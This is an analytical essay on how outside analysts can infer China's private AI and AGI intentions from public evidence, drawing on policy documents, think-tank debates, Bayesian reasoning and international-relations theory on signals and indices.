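# Inferring a rival state's private AI intentions from public evidence: what outside analysts can and cannot know

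## Why outsiders have to infer what a state intends

Governments and AI companies often defend the pace of their own work by pointing to what a rival country is trying to do. In the United States the rival is nearly always China, and few of the people who cite China's aims have any way of checking them. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, set out the reasoning that the journalist Derek Thompson often hears in conversations about AI safety:

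1. America has to slow its AI development, or it may build a machine that people cannot control.
2. America cannot slow down unless China does.
3. China will not slow down.
4. So America cannot slow down.

The argument depends on the third step, which nobody can look up. Whether China would slow down depends on what a small number of Chinese leaders want, and on what they would decide in circumstances that have not yet arisen, such as an American slowdown or an American offer of a joint one. The step is therefore a claim about private intention, which is what decision-makers mean to do, as distinct from what they say and what they are able to do. Thompson reports that very intelligent people in the AI industry say "I'm not a China expert, but…" and then use this claim to defend American strategy.

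People in the AI debate have long claimed that China would keep developing AI even if the United States slowed down. Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots* reprints a remark to a Vox reporter by a Microsoft executive who did not "believe for a moment" that Chinese institutions would slow down because Americans had chosen to. Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) reports that on 15 September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, ruled out a moratorium on AI development because "we will lose our edge to China".

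Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, told ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, that the argument that China would jump ahead of a slower America was "absolutely correct". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, later called for slower progress and proposed that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Two months after that, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still thought a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first, and still wanted coordination with China on safety. These views are consistent, because "China will not slow down" can mean either that China would not follow if America slowed down alone, or that China would refuse a joint slowdown that each side could verify. The four-step argument depends on both claims, and evidence for one is not evidence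 for the other.

People sometimes describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing on whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Thompson that this dynamic is real. But anyone who describes it this way is assuming that Beijing would rather press on even if Washington stopped. If Chinese leaders would rather hold back as long as the Americans did too, the situation isn't a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement that both sides could verify might last.

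### Why China is the main case

The most obvious reason is that China is the only country close enough to matter. VandeHei (2026) calls it America's only real competition in AI in *Inside China's mind on AI*. Tulsi Gabbard, as Director of National Intelligence, told the House intelligence committee that US intelligence agencies consider it the most capable competitor (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, 2026).

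American policy also relies heavily on beliefs about China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the fear of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Since then, officials and companies have cited the race to argue for restrictions on chip exports, larger military budgets and lighter regulation. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a Californian safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an official advisory body, asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build human-level AI. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* called the commission's evidence threadbare.

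China's intentions are hard to judge from outside. The Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, deliberates in private and issues short official summaries. Analysts of American policy can watch hearings and read detailed budget requests. Much less material of this kind is available for China, and most of it is in Chinese, which few people in the American debate read.

Chinese observers also have to infer American intentions from public evidence. On 16 September 2026, Qi (2026) reported in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, published in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, that Chinese experts believed both sides of the American argument over slowing down AI wanted to contain China. Those experts had Johnson's remarks and Amodei's essay to go on, as any American reader did. They treated the public quarrel as cover for a shared aim, and almost no statement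 from either camp could refute that reading.

### AGI, frontier AI and compute

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, though definitions vary. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, requires human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* requires it on most cognitive tasks. The less a definition requires, the more governments will seem to be pursuing AGI, since a government that merely wants useful software wants some of the same things.

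AGI is better defined without the strategic advantage that would go to whoever reached it first, though The Wire China, a magazine about China's economy, includes that advantage in its account. CNAS argues that AGI would not turn into geopolitical power by itself, because a state would still have to apply it to valuable tasks at a tolerable cost. A Chinese official could therefore want AGI but doubt that it would give China a decisive advantage. Translation also makes intentions harder to infer, because the usual Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI". Depending on the translator's choice, the same sentence can sound like a bid for superhuman machines or like an industrial policy.

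Frontier AI means the most capable models that exist at a given time, so which models count as frontier can change with each major release. A company can work at the frontier simply because customers pay for the best model, without having any view about AGI.

Compute means the specialised chips on which companies train and run AI models, and the data centres that house those chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Compute also attracts outside analysts because they can count some of it. Brookings put the AI spending that four American companies had announced for 2026 at $650 billion, which anyone can compare with the equivalent Chinese figures.

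But counting chips can miss some work toward AGI. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang et al., 2025) documents Chinese state support for AI in robots and drones, which Chinese planners value both commercially and as a path to AGI. An analyst who assumed that AGI requires giant data centres would not count this work as pursuit of AGI.

### Intention, capability, plan and prediction

A good deal of what people offer as knowledge of China's intentions is really knowledge of something else.

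| Kind of claim | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | China aims to displace the US as global AI leader by 2030 (Gabbard) | Knowing what Chinese leaders have decided |
| Capability | China trails the most advanced American AI by about half a year (VandeHei) | Testing the models, counting the chips |
| Published plan | China is to bring AI into 90% of its economy by 2030 (VandeHei) | Reading the document |
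| Prediction | China will not slow down (Thompson's third step) | Waiting |

The four do not always match in practice. The half-year gap does not show whether a government wants AGI, since one short of chips may badly want it and one with plenty may want only better factories. A plan instructs officials and companies, but its drafters know that foreigners will read it too. They may leave out an aim that would alarm a rival, or include one that nobody intends to fund.

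Predictions cause the most confusion, because they can come true for reasons unrelated to a government's aims. Suppose that China's leaders did not care about AGI. Chinese companies might still release better models every few months to win customers from one another, and a forecaster who had said "China will not slow down" would be right. But the way to slow China down would depend on what its leaders wanted. Leaders who were indifferent to AGI might agree to restrain their companies because they would give up little by doing so, whereas leaders whose strategy depended on AGI would not.

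A state may also have no settled intention to infer. *The Bitter Lessons*, a Hyperdimensional essay by someone who worked on the US government's own AI strategy, compares the United States and China to ships sailing for a destination that neither can clearly imagine. CNAS describes China's approach to AGI as a messy and still-developing mix. If this is right, analysts can at most infer which way a state is leaning, and that may change before their analysis is published.

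### Who makes these judgements, and from what

Intelligence agencies have intercepted messages, human informants and classified satellites, but the public gets their conclusions without the evidence. Gabbard's sentence about 2030 states an intention, but she gave no basis for it in her testimony, and the date matches the one in the State Council's 2017 plan. An outsider cannot tell whether secret sources confirmed the aim or whether the agencies, too, were relying largely on a published document. Gabbard's word "displace" is stronger than the plan's ambition as Transformer describes it, which is to be *a* world leader. The agencies may know something more, or they may have read the plan in the least friendly way.

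Access to secret information is still useful, if only for rejecting bad claims. Transformer recounts a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the story was a sales pitch.

Everyone else works from public evidence, meaning anything a person can lawfully obtain without secret sources. Think-tank researchers read plans and speeches and brief legislators. Translators decide which Chinese documents English-speaking readers see and how those documents are worded. For example, *China's AI Strategy*, from the American Enterprise Institute, relies on a translation by the newsletter writer Bill Bishop for its reading of an April 2025 Politburo session on AI. Other specialists track chips and data centres through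 trade records, company filings and commercial satellite images. Journalists interview all of these people, as Thompson did with a dozen of them, and sometimes obtain a document that no one meant to release.

The material they share includes:

- speeches and official summaries of meetings, such as the one that Bishop translated;
- plans, above all the 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026, in which VandeHei counts 52 mentions of AI, five times as many as half a decade earlier;
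- budgets, procurement notices and announcements of investment;
- company filings and earnings calls, in some of which Chinese AI developers have talked about AI that improves itself, as the economist Martin Chorzempa told Thompson;
- scientific papers, including a growing number on what Chinese researchers call "L5" AI, which could govern its own improvement without human intervention;
- leaks, such as the transcript of a closed investor meeting in May 2026 at which the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, Liang Wenfeng, spoke of building AGI;
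- physical traces such as data centres, power lines and shipments of chips.

That is a lot of material, but little of it bears directly on what the state intends. *China's Cognitive AI Research*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warned that the United States and its allies lacked the means to gather detailed enough information to make rational decisions. It added that agreements based on trust would be "sterile" without open access to scientific literature. Several of the items listed also concern companies and scientists, whose ambitions may differ from the state's.

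Analysts can also disagree when they have the same evidence. In April 2026 Chan (2026), a fellow of the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that achieving AGI was not Chinese policymakers' goal. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues the opposite. Part of that dispute concerns the "AI+" plan, which the State Council issued in August 2025 to spread AI through the economy. Transformer's reporter points out that the plan never mentions AGI. The Jamestown analysis treats the plan as part of China's pursuit of AGI, because it ties the most advanced models to industrial upgrading and to milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035. The plan is public, so better access would not resolve this disagreement, which is about what a government that wanted AGI would have written.

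### How far a piece of evidence should move a judgement

That last question has a standard form in probability theory. An analyst starts with prior odds, the odds given to a hypothesis before the new evidence arrives. The evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable it is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an official speech includes a phrase about "seizing the commanding heights of AI". An analyst judges that such a phrase would have a 60% chance of appearing if the state is racing and a 40% chance if it is not (both numbers are invented). The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 40, or 1.5. If the analyst began at even odds, the odds are now 1.5 to 1, so the probability of racing has risen only from 50% to 60%. Evidence with a ratio of 20 would have raised it to about 95%, and evidence with a ratio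 of 1 would have left it at 50%, however alarming it sounded.

The usual mistake is to treat the phrase as proof because it fits a racing state well. It fits a state that is not racing almost as well, since officials everywhere like to talk about leadership. The result also depends on the analyst's initial estimate. A colleague who had put the chance of racing at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, would multiply by the same 1.5 and arrive at about 27%. The two would still be 33 points apart, even though both had read the speech correctly.

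The 40% is usually the harder figure to defend, because the analyst has to describe in detail what China would be like if it were not racing and what its officials would say. The analyst first has to decide what "racing" means, since the word can cover anything from wanting a strong AI industry to running a state crash programme.

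## What would count as racing, and by whom

The weakest sense of racing is leadership competition, which means wanting to be first or near first in AI as an industry. National AI plans, subsidies for chipmakers and campaigns to win foreign customers are all evidence of it. A government can do these things while believing AGI is a fantasy, just as it can want the world's best car industry without a theory of how cars will develop. Hardly anyone denies that China is racing in this sense, and the United States is too. VandeHei writes that both countries expect whichever has the most powerful AI to set global standards and to win economically and militarily.

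Frontier catch-up means trying to match the best existing models, whatever the final goal. A lab that is catching up spends heavily on training large general models, compares its models with the latest American release and seeks better chips wherever it can. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) mentions an allegation that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, has used advanced Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Catch-up behavior reveals little about a lab's final goal, since better models also attract customers.

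AGI priority means treating AGI as a more important goal than other uses of AI. The evidence to look for is an actor giving up other benefits to pursue AGI. A ministry with this priority would take chips away from hospital and factory projects and give them to whoever was training the largest models. A company would pass up profitable products to keep its researchers on long-range work. Including AGI in a list of aims doesn't show that it ranks above the others.

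The definition of AGI also matters. Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, found that Chinese labs define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. A company can pursue that goal without believing that whoever reaches it first wins everything. The LessWrong forum post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) describes Chinese AI companies as "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning they are convinced that AGI is coming and will change the world, but not convinced of the same about artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far beyond human ability.

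In the strongest sense, racing means a crash programme, in which the state centrally directs an effort to concentrate money, chips and people on reaching AGI first. The usual comparison is the Manhattan Project. An observer would expect to see a few enormous computing clusters instead of many small ones, and a single body with authority over the companies. Leading researchers might move to the same sites and stop publishing.

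Centralisation alone could mislead analysts, though. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes three ways Beijing might handle a Chinese model as strong as Mythos, one of Anthropic's most powerful models. In the most closed, the model stays inside labs and ministries, and everyone else hears only rumours. A government might do this because it feared hackers or feared losing control of information, without caring who reached AGI first.

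Evidence of a crash programme is also evidence of the weaker kinds of racing, except that people who expect AGI to come from robots may not try to match the best language models. But the reverse is not true. For example, a subsidy for chipmakers is evidence of leadership competition but only very weak evidence of a crash programme. People often cite such subsidies as if the two were the same.

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* sorts AI competition differently, into a simple race to a benchmark, an arms race, an innovation race and a platform race. These categories describe the competition itself, including how many countries can win it. They are less useful for inferring intentions, because a government may wrongly believe it is in an arms race and will act on that belief.

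### Which China?

"China" in a headline may mean the top leadership (Xi Jinping and the Politburo), the ministries, the provincial and city governments, or the AI companies. Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, reports on Chinese developers who want to close the gap with American labs in AI that improves itself, but the headline calls them "China". Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, distinguishes a race between a handful of companies from a race between two superpowers. Analysts need to divide China more finely, because its ministries and cities have their own budgets and aims.

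Local governments are the easiest to misread. According to Graylin and colleagues, regional leaders answer to their superiors for job creation, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability. In 2023 Anhui province co-hosted a national competition in "general artificial intelligence" that drew more than 300 project teams, and winners who set up in the province could receive subsidies. This looks at least as much like an effort to recruit start-ups as like progress toward AGI, though the Jamestown Foundation counts it as the latter.

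Ministries present a similar problem. ChinaTalk describes a funding round in which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology listed AGI as a focus area alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. Officials who thought AGI mattered more than everything else probably would not have grouped it with these other technologies.

Matt Sheehan told Thompson that AI is "far and away" the technology China's top leadership cares most about, but that Xi sees it as an aid to a huge number of industries. The leadership could care more about AI than about any other technology and still care little about AGI. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) adds that Beijing resists the version of AGI in which models train themselves beyond human control, which in effect means beyond the control of Communist Party bodies.

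Putting the actors against the senses gives sixteen separate questions. The entries below are a reading of the public evidence in late 2026.

| | Leadership competition | Frontier catch-up | AGI priority | Crash programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top leadership | Yes | Calls for breakthroughs, along with much else | Disputed | No public sign |
| Ministries | Yes | Some funding for general models | Unlikely; AGI is one item among many | No public sign |
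| Local governments | Yes, largely for jobs and growth | Some, through subsidies and shared compute | In the names of some programmes | Beyond their means |
| AI companies | Yes | Yes, at the leading labs | Some, such as DeepSeek | Only as participants in a state effort |

Many disputes about China are between people who are describing different actors. Chan told Congress that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers, a claim about the leadership and the ministries. That claim can be true even if Martin Chorzempa was also right when he told Thompson that Chinese firms are more convinced of AGI than most people believe.

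Other disagreements remain after the sorting. In a report on AI development in Wuhan, CSET states that China and the United States are in a race to build AGI, and that DeepSeek shares this aim with other companies, research institutes and the national government. CSET's answer in the top-leadership cell is therefore "yes", which contradicts Chan's "no".

### The case that China is pursuing AGI

The fullest version of this case is the one that the Jamestown Foundation published in October 2025, which calls AGI a top-priority project of the Party's technology planners. It has four premises:

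1. General intelligence has been among the state's research aims since 2017.
2. Ministries and local governments have since built institutions to pursue it.
3. Adoption and frontier research are inseparable parts of one strategy.
4. State bodies, elite labs and companies work in concert to carry that strategy out, under what the Party calls the "new national system".

Jamestown bases the early date on a research topic in the 2017 AI plan and on a 2018 speech in which Xi urged scientists to explore uncharted areas of AI. Jamestown concedes that Xi did not use the term AGI, but holds that the speech presupposed the ambition to build it. But a leader who wanted only scientific prestige and better factories could have given the same speech, so the speech's likelihood ratio is close to 1.

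The institutions are better evidence. In 2020 the Beijing city government and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, led by Song-Chun Zhu, a computer-vision researcher who had returned from the University of California, Los Angeles. Its task is to build agents with people's core cognitive abilities. The ambiguity of the Chinese term hardly matters here, because the state is funding research that is plainly about human-like intelligence. In 2023 the city introduced measures to pool compute, fund research on large models and explore new paths to AGI through robots and brain-inspired systems. Shanghai announced its own programme in April 2025.

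The Skeptic in ChinaTalk's debate, discussed below, objects that the details of such local policies are mostly about healthcare, government services, urban management and self-driving cars. A large state also funds many research institutes. The institutions show that parts of the Chinese state pursue AGI, but not how much this matters to top leaders.

The argument rests mainly on the claim that adoption and frontier research belong together. In Jamestown's account, adoption brings the Party legitimacy and commercial returns, while breakthroughs bring technological self-reliance and open the way to AGI. Heavy spending on adoption therefore does not show that Beijing is indifferent to AGI. Hannas and colleagues describe how adoption could lead to AGI. If AGI will come from machines that learn by acting in the physical world, then filling factories with robots is a step toward it.

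There are good objections to counting AI adoption as AGI work. A government that wanted only growth would also push adoption, so analysts can't use it to tell the two aims apart. Counting it also leaves Beijing almost no way to look uninterested in AGI. The commercial link between adoption and AGI is also weaker than the argument requires. Graylin and colleagues report that text and general-assistant models earn little inside China and that foreign demand has become the main source of growth. In the 2026 essay *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian suggests that the state's interest in robots is probably a response to a low birth rate and a shrinking workforce.

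Jamestown treats company statements as evidence about the Party because of its last premise, that companies and the state act together. Alibaba's chief executive told an audience that AGI is a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal, and Jamestown concludes that the Party-state now considers general intelligence attainable and necessary. His remarks alone don't establish the Party-state's view, and companies and officials do not always want the same things. Graylin found that central and local governments are both seeking shares in AI start-ups, and that firms hoping to expand abroad often resist because state ownership can hurt them there.

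Jamestown presents quite good evidence that parts of the Chinese state are pursuing AGI. The stronger claim, that AGI is a top priority, depends on treating AI adoption as evidence for it.

### The case that China is not racing to AGI

In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, September 2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the researcher Kristy Loke give three reasons for the claim in their title. First, most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and consider current methods a promising step toward it but probably not enough. Second, China's top leaders have not made AGI a national priority and want AI to help move the economy away from low-cost exports. Third, there is no sign of a project like the Manhattan Project. In a Brookings essay on China's multiple AI races, Kyle Chan adds that Chinese companies, apart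 from DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk less about AGI, and that the companies compete on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products.

The premise about advisers concerns timing, and someone who expects AGI in twenty years may still want to develop it first. Advice also changes. Qian notes that Zheng Nanning, the professor who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, sees AGI as machines that perceive, act in and adapt to the physical and social world. By November 2026, according to jacquesthibs, the Party's theory journal was warning that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. People who worry about that presumably take very powerful AI seriously, but the worry could as easily lead them to hold back as to hurry.

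The case that AGI is not a priority for China's leaders has weakened but still holds. Qian points out that the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 lists the exploration of AGI separately from general-purpose models, so it no longer works to explain that officials only meant general-purpose AI. However, the plan's executive summary does not mention AGI. According to American Affairs, a policy journal, perhaps the most influential Chinese view in practice treats AI as a general-purpose technology, much like electricity. It is still fair to say that AGI is not a declared national priority, but not that national policy ignores it.

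The absence of a Manhattan-type project rules out only a visible crash programme. A state could make AGI its top priority and still prefer to let companies compete to build it.

Later evidence has weakened the premise about companies most. Chorzempa lists both DeepSeek and Moonshot among the firms that name AGI as their goal. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu, another leading lab, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Qian describes similar work at organisations that seldom mention AGI. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers widely regard as purely commercial, announced in February 2026 that AI was generating 80% of its newly committed code. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute built a system that records how AI agents use tools and feeds the records back into training. Neither organisation called this recursive self-improvement, although an American lab might have. In September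 2026 The Wire China itself published an article calling it a misconception that Chinese labs were not focused on the frontier. The article attributed this to analysts who read Beijing's interest in deployment as a sign that China is "not AGI-pilled".

In early 2025, ChinaTalk staged a debate between a Believer, who holds that China is racing to beat the United States to AGI, and a Skeptic. In that debate, being "AGI-pilled" means thinking that AI is likely to surpass people in essentially all relevant kinds of thinking within years rather than decades, and that this prospect is worth enormous investment now.

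Some of the exchanges settle little. The Believer points out that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek met with Premier Li Qiang and with Xi. The Skeptic answers that Chinese leaders meet many companies every year, and that hardware firms such as Huawei and BYD had the most prestigious seats. When the Skeptic quotes a vice premier's promise that China would not join in unrestrained international competition, the Believer dismisses it as diplomacy. An analyst who dismisses every reassuring statement as cover but accepts every ambitious one as sincere will conclude that China is racing whatever its officials say.

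The argument from regulation is stronger. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for rules and a licence before releasing it to the public. The Skeptic infers that Beijing will slow AI down to maintain control and social stability. The delay is evidence that the government is not in a hurry, but it is weaker evidence that AGI is not a priority, because the licence governed public release and a lab can keep training larger models while it waits.

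The best exchange is about chips. China had no clusters of 100,000 chips. The Believer blames American export controls and says Chinese companies would build such clusters if they had the chips. The Skeptic replies that China added enough AI chips in 2024 alone to build several, but that they sat in small, scattered and often under-used clusters. On the Skeptic's view, China lacked anyone who believed in AGI strongly enough to pull the chips together. This is the right kind of evidence because it bears on what people chose to do with the chips they had, but it is not conclusive. The chips may also have stayed scattered because it is hard to make provinces and companies give up chips they have already bought.

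ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially about the government, and found no sign of a "whole nation" effort to centralise resources. It also warned that the debate reflected only the situation at the time. A radical centralisation of resources, combined with a change of tone in public statements, could signal that China had changed course.

### The case that there is no single Chinese will

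ChinaTalk also criticised its own question for treating China as a single actor, and Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, has taken that criticism furthest. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian writes that anyone who wonders how seriously China takes AGI should first decide what they mean by AGI and whom they mean by China.

Qian's first premise is that "AGI" has no common meaning. "Way to AGI", the wiki named in her title, is a Chinese online guide to AI that had drawn more than 2 million visitors by September 2025. It recommends 129 foreign sources, and Qian counts three that focus explicitly on AGI. Among the wiki's hundreds of documents, she found two articles about AGI as a concept, both by the same author and mostly about business. The rest teach people to build and sell simple chatbots. An analyst who counted Chinese uses of "AGI" would include much of this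 material.

Her second premise is that the groups want different things. Policymakers want AI to solve near-term economic problems. Many leading scientists want human-level intelligence and expect it to come from machines that learn through physical interaction. Companies want customers, and some of them also want AGI. Her third premise is that state-backed labs interpret the government's AI+ plan creatively to justify research they wanted to do anyway, and that some of the scientists' ideas then turn up in national plans. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" and describes the pursuit of AGI as a bottom-up movement.

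There is some direct evidence that China's officials and AI labs are not fully coordinated. In July 2026 Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models. Lab leaders at the Shanghai conference that month told Graylin that they had felt no government pressure to close their models. Graylin sees three possible explanations: the labs had not yet heard about the plan, officials disagreed among themselves, or the planned restriction was narrower than reported. In the first two cases, even a well-connected Chinese executive could not have told a foreigner what "China" intended.

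Jacob Stokes of CNAS reaches a similar view using a different approach. His August 2026 report considers four interpretations of whether and how far China is pursuing AGI, and concludes that the truth is probably a mixture of all four. Stokes finds that AGI is rising among Beijing's AI priorities but does not guide China's AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and may never do so. This conclusion has the merit of allowing for change, but it is hard to prove wrong without knowing how much each interpretation contributes to the mixture and what would change the proportions.

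The obvious objection to Qian's position is that China's ruling party can impose its will when it chooses. The Skeptic cites Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, whom a premier courted in 2013 and whose company regulators later humbled. If Xi decided on a crash programme, the present variety of opinion might not last long. Qian describes China without such a decision, and she acknowledges this when she writes about what will follow if Beijing decides to "race" toward AGI rather than "explore" it.

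A second objection is that some questions are about one actor. If Washington proposes a joint slowdown, China's top leadership will decide whether to accept. The hobbyists' and mayors' views on AGI will then matter much less than Beijing's ability to make the companies comply. The claim that "China will not slow down" is therefore mostly about what the leadership wants and how well it controls everyone else. Qian's evidence is more relevant to the leadership's control than to its intentions.

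### A fast follower as a test

Broadly, Chinese companies in late 2026 say they want AGI and release models some months behind the leader's, while their government pays to spread AI through factories, schools and hospitals. Chorzempa told Thompson that Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers, and that they expect the Americans to deal with the hard problems of security and alignment (making an AI system do what people intend) and plan to borrow the results.

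Every part of such a country is racing in the sense of leadership competition. Its leading companies are also engaged in frontier catch-up, and some of them may put AGI first. Its government does neither with much conviction, and nobody is running a crash programme. Reports that the country's labs are racing to AGI and that its government is not could therefore both be true.

Goals within the company row are harder to tell apart. While a lab is behind, catching up and putting AGI first look almost the same from outside, since both call for more compute, better researchers and close study of the leader's methods. The difference would show if the lab drew level. A company that wanted only to match the best could then cut back on its largest training runs and sell what it had, whereas one that wanted AGI would keep going at its own expense. Chinese labs have not drawn level with the American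 frontier overall, so outsiders have not seen which they would do. An American slowdown might help them draw level sooner, which is one reason their past behaviour is a poor guide to how they would respond to it.

DeepSeek is hard to classify as either a company or an arm of the state. Graylin and colleagues report that it is now partly state-owned and has no conventional business model, and that its valuation depends partly on an expectation that the state will underwrite its long-term success. It is moving toward models that handle images and sound as well as text, because it considers this a prerequisite for AGI. If the state keeps such a lab in business, it is paying for AGI research, whatever its reason.

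The state's reason for backing DeepSeek affects what happens next. Leaders who value the lab as a national champion might be content with a strong, cheap model that the world admires, while leaders who wanted AGI would let it lose money for years on research with no product in sight. The terms of the state's investment, especially whether they require DeepSeek to deliver applications, would help analysts distinguish these motives.

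### Washington seen from Beijing

An analyst in Beijing who tried to judge American intentions from public evidence would find plenty to cause alarm, and could infer a crash programme from it. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for an AGI "Manhattan Project". In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race". The heads of the leading companies say they are building AGI, and Qian reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI has set 2028 as the target for AI that builds its own successor.

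Some Chinese scholars read the evidence roughly this way. Lu Chuanying's study of Chinese and American paths to AGI appears in a Tsinghua University collection with essays by Xiao, Sun and colleagues. Lu has written for China-US Focus, a website on relations between the two countries, that an executive order and a research plan from the first Trump administration reinforced a strategy of leadership in AGI, though the titles of both documents refer only to artificial intelligence. Lu also presents Stargate, a private data-centre venture led by OpenAI, as the cornerstone of a January 2025 executive order on AI infrastructure. But President Biden signed that order a week before the companies announced Stargate, by which time Trump had taken office. Di Dongsheng compares the American pursuit of AI to a quest for divine enlightenment, and thinks Americans fear that China will be first to reach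 the "singularity", the moment when machines surpass human abilities.

Lu's method resembles Jamestown's. Both find AGI in texts about AI, Lu in American documents and Jamestown in a Chinese speech. Both also see a single strategy in decisions that different people made over several years.

A more careful analyst in Beijing would assess the evidence actor by actor. The commission's recommendation did not commit Congress or the president to spend anything. The commission's job is to warn about China, so it might well have made the recommendation whether or not the government was interested. The analyst would therefore raise the estimated probability of a crash programme only a little.

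The Action Plan is harder to classify. It is strong evidence that the US is competing for leadership in AI, but mixed evidence that it is prioritising AGI. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* cites the plan as an expression of a strategy that assumes a decisive race with Beijing to AGI and calls for moving as fast as possible and denying China chips. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, writing in The Wire China, thought the Trump administration seemed more sceptical about AGI than its predecessor and more concerned with keeping American technology dominant around the world. Brookings notes that the plan supports open-source models, which anyone can download. That would be an odd choice for a government whose overriding aim was to reach AGI first and keep it from its rival.

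The top-leadership row can change with an election, and an estimate of American intentions from 2024 would have needed revising at least twice. Transformer reports that key members of the Biden administration grew more concerned about the prospect of AGI after the release of ChatGPT, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke cite reports that an AGI lead over China was part of the motive for Biden's chip controls. jacquesthibs writes that President Trump said in November 2026 that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI.

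The analyst's suspicion would be largely correct about the companies. The leading American labs do put AGI first, and they are spending on a scale that few governments could match. The analyst should discount what they say about China, because talk of a race helps them lobby. On The Beijing Brief (Brookings, 2026), a guest named Edelman said that the race story is "instrumentalized on both sides", and more so in the United States. The companies' statements about their own aims are more believable, because they have put so much money behind those aims.

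It would be a mistake to attribute American companies' AGI aims to Washington, just as it is a mistake to attribute Liang Wenfeng's to Beijing. But the mistake may matter less in the American case. If private companies can concentrate chips, money and researchers on AGI without state direction, a rival faces much the same result as if the government had ordered it. An analyst in Beijing who misjudged what the White House wants could still correctly expect the United States to keep pushing toward AGI.

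American readers can see the flaws in Lu's account because they know roughly how much a commission's recommendation matters and which president signed what. Few of them have a similar sense of how much a notice from the Shanghai city government matters.

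## Which kinds of evidence reveal intentions

A notice from the Shanghai city government reveals little about the city's aims if a city with different aims would have issued it too. Political scientists have studied this kind of problem since the Cold War, mostly as it applies to armies. Much of their vocabulary comes from Robert Jervis, whose book *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) examined how states shape the conclusions others draw about them.

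Jervis separated signals from indices. A signal is a statement or act that a state uses to tell others what it intends, such as a minister's speech about sharing AI with the world. A state can often send one easily whether or not it is true. An index is evidence that observers believe is tied to the state's real aims and hard for it to manipulate. The number of engineers a lab assigns to long-range research is closer to an index, provided the lab expects no outsider to find out. *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, an account of his work, traces the distinction to the sociologist Erving Goffman's study of how people present themselves in daily life and the economist Thomas Schelling's work on bargaining.

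Whether something counts as an index depends on the observer's theory. For example, riots in a rival's cities are an index of aggression only to people who believe that governments start foreign quarrels to distract from trouble at home. An index can stop working once the state learns that others rely on it. A government that knows foreigners judge its ambitions by the size of its data centres can spread its chips over many small ones.

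### Why governments misstate their aims

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives the standard account of why one government cannot simply ask another what it wants. Fearon points out that war is costly for both sides, so there should usually be a settlement both would prefer. His account has to explain why Germany's leaders in 1914, if they were unsure whether Russia and Britain would fight, could not find out by asking.

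Fearon answers with a simple model in which state A decides how much to take from state B without knowing how willing B is to fight. Before A decides, B can announce anything without penalty. If A took less whenever B sounded determined, B would sound determined even if it would never fight, so A would learn nothing from the announcement.

On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect because German leaders expected Russia to say that. Three days earlier, their foreign secretary had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Germany had sound reasons for discounting the warning, but the Russians meant it.

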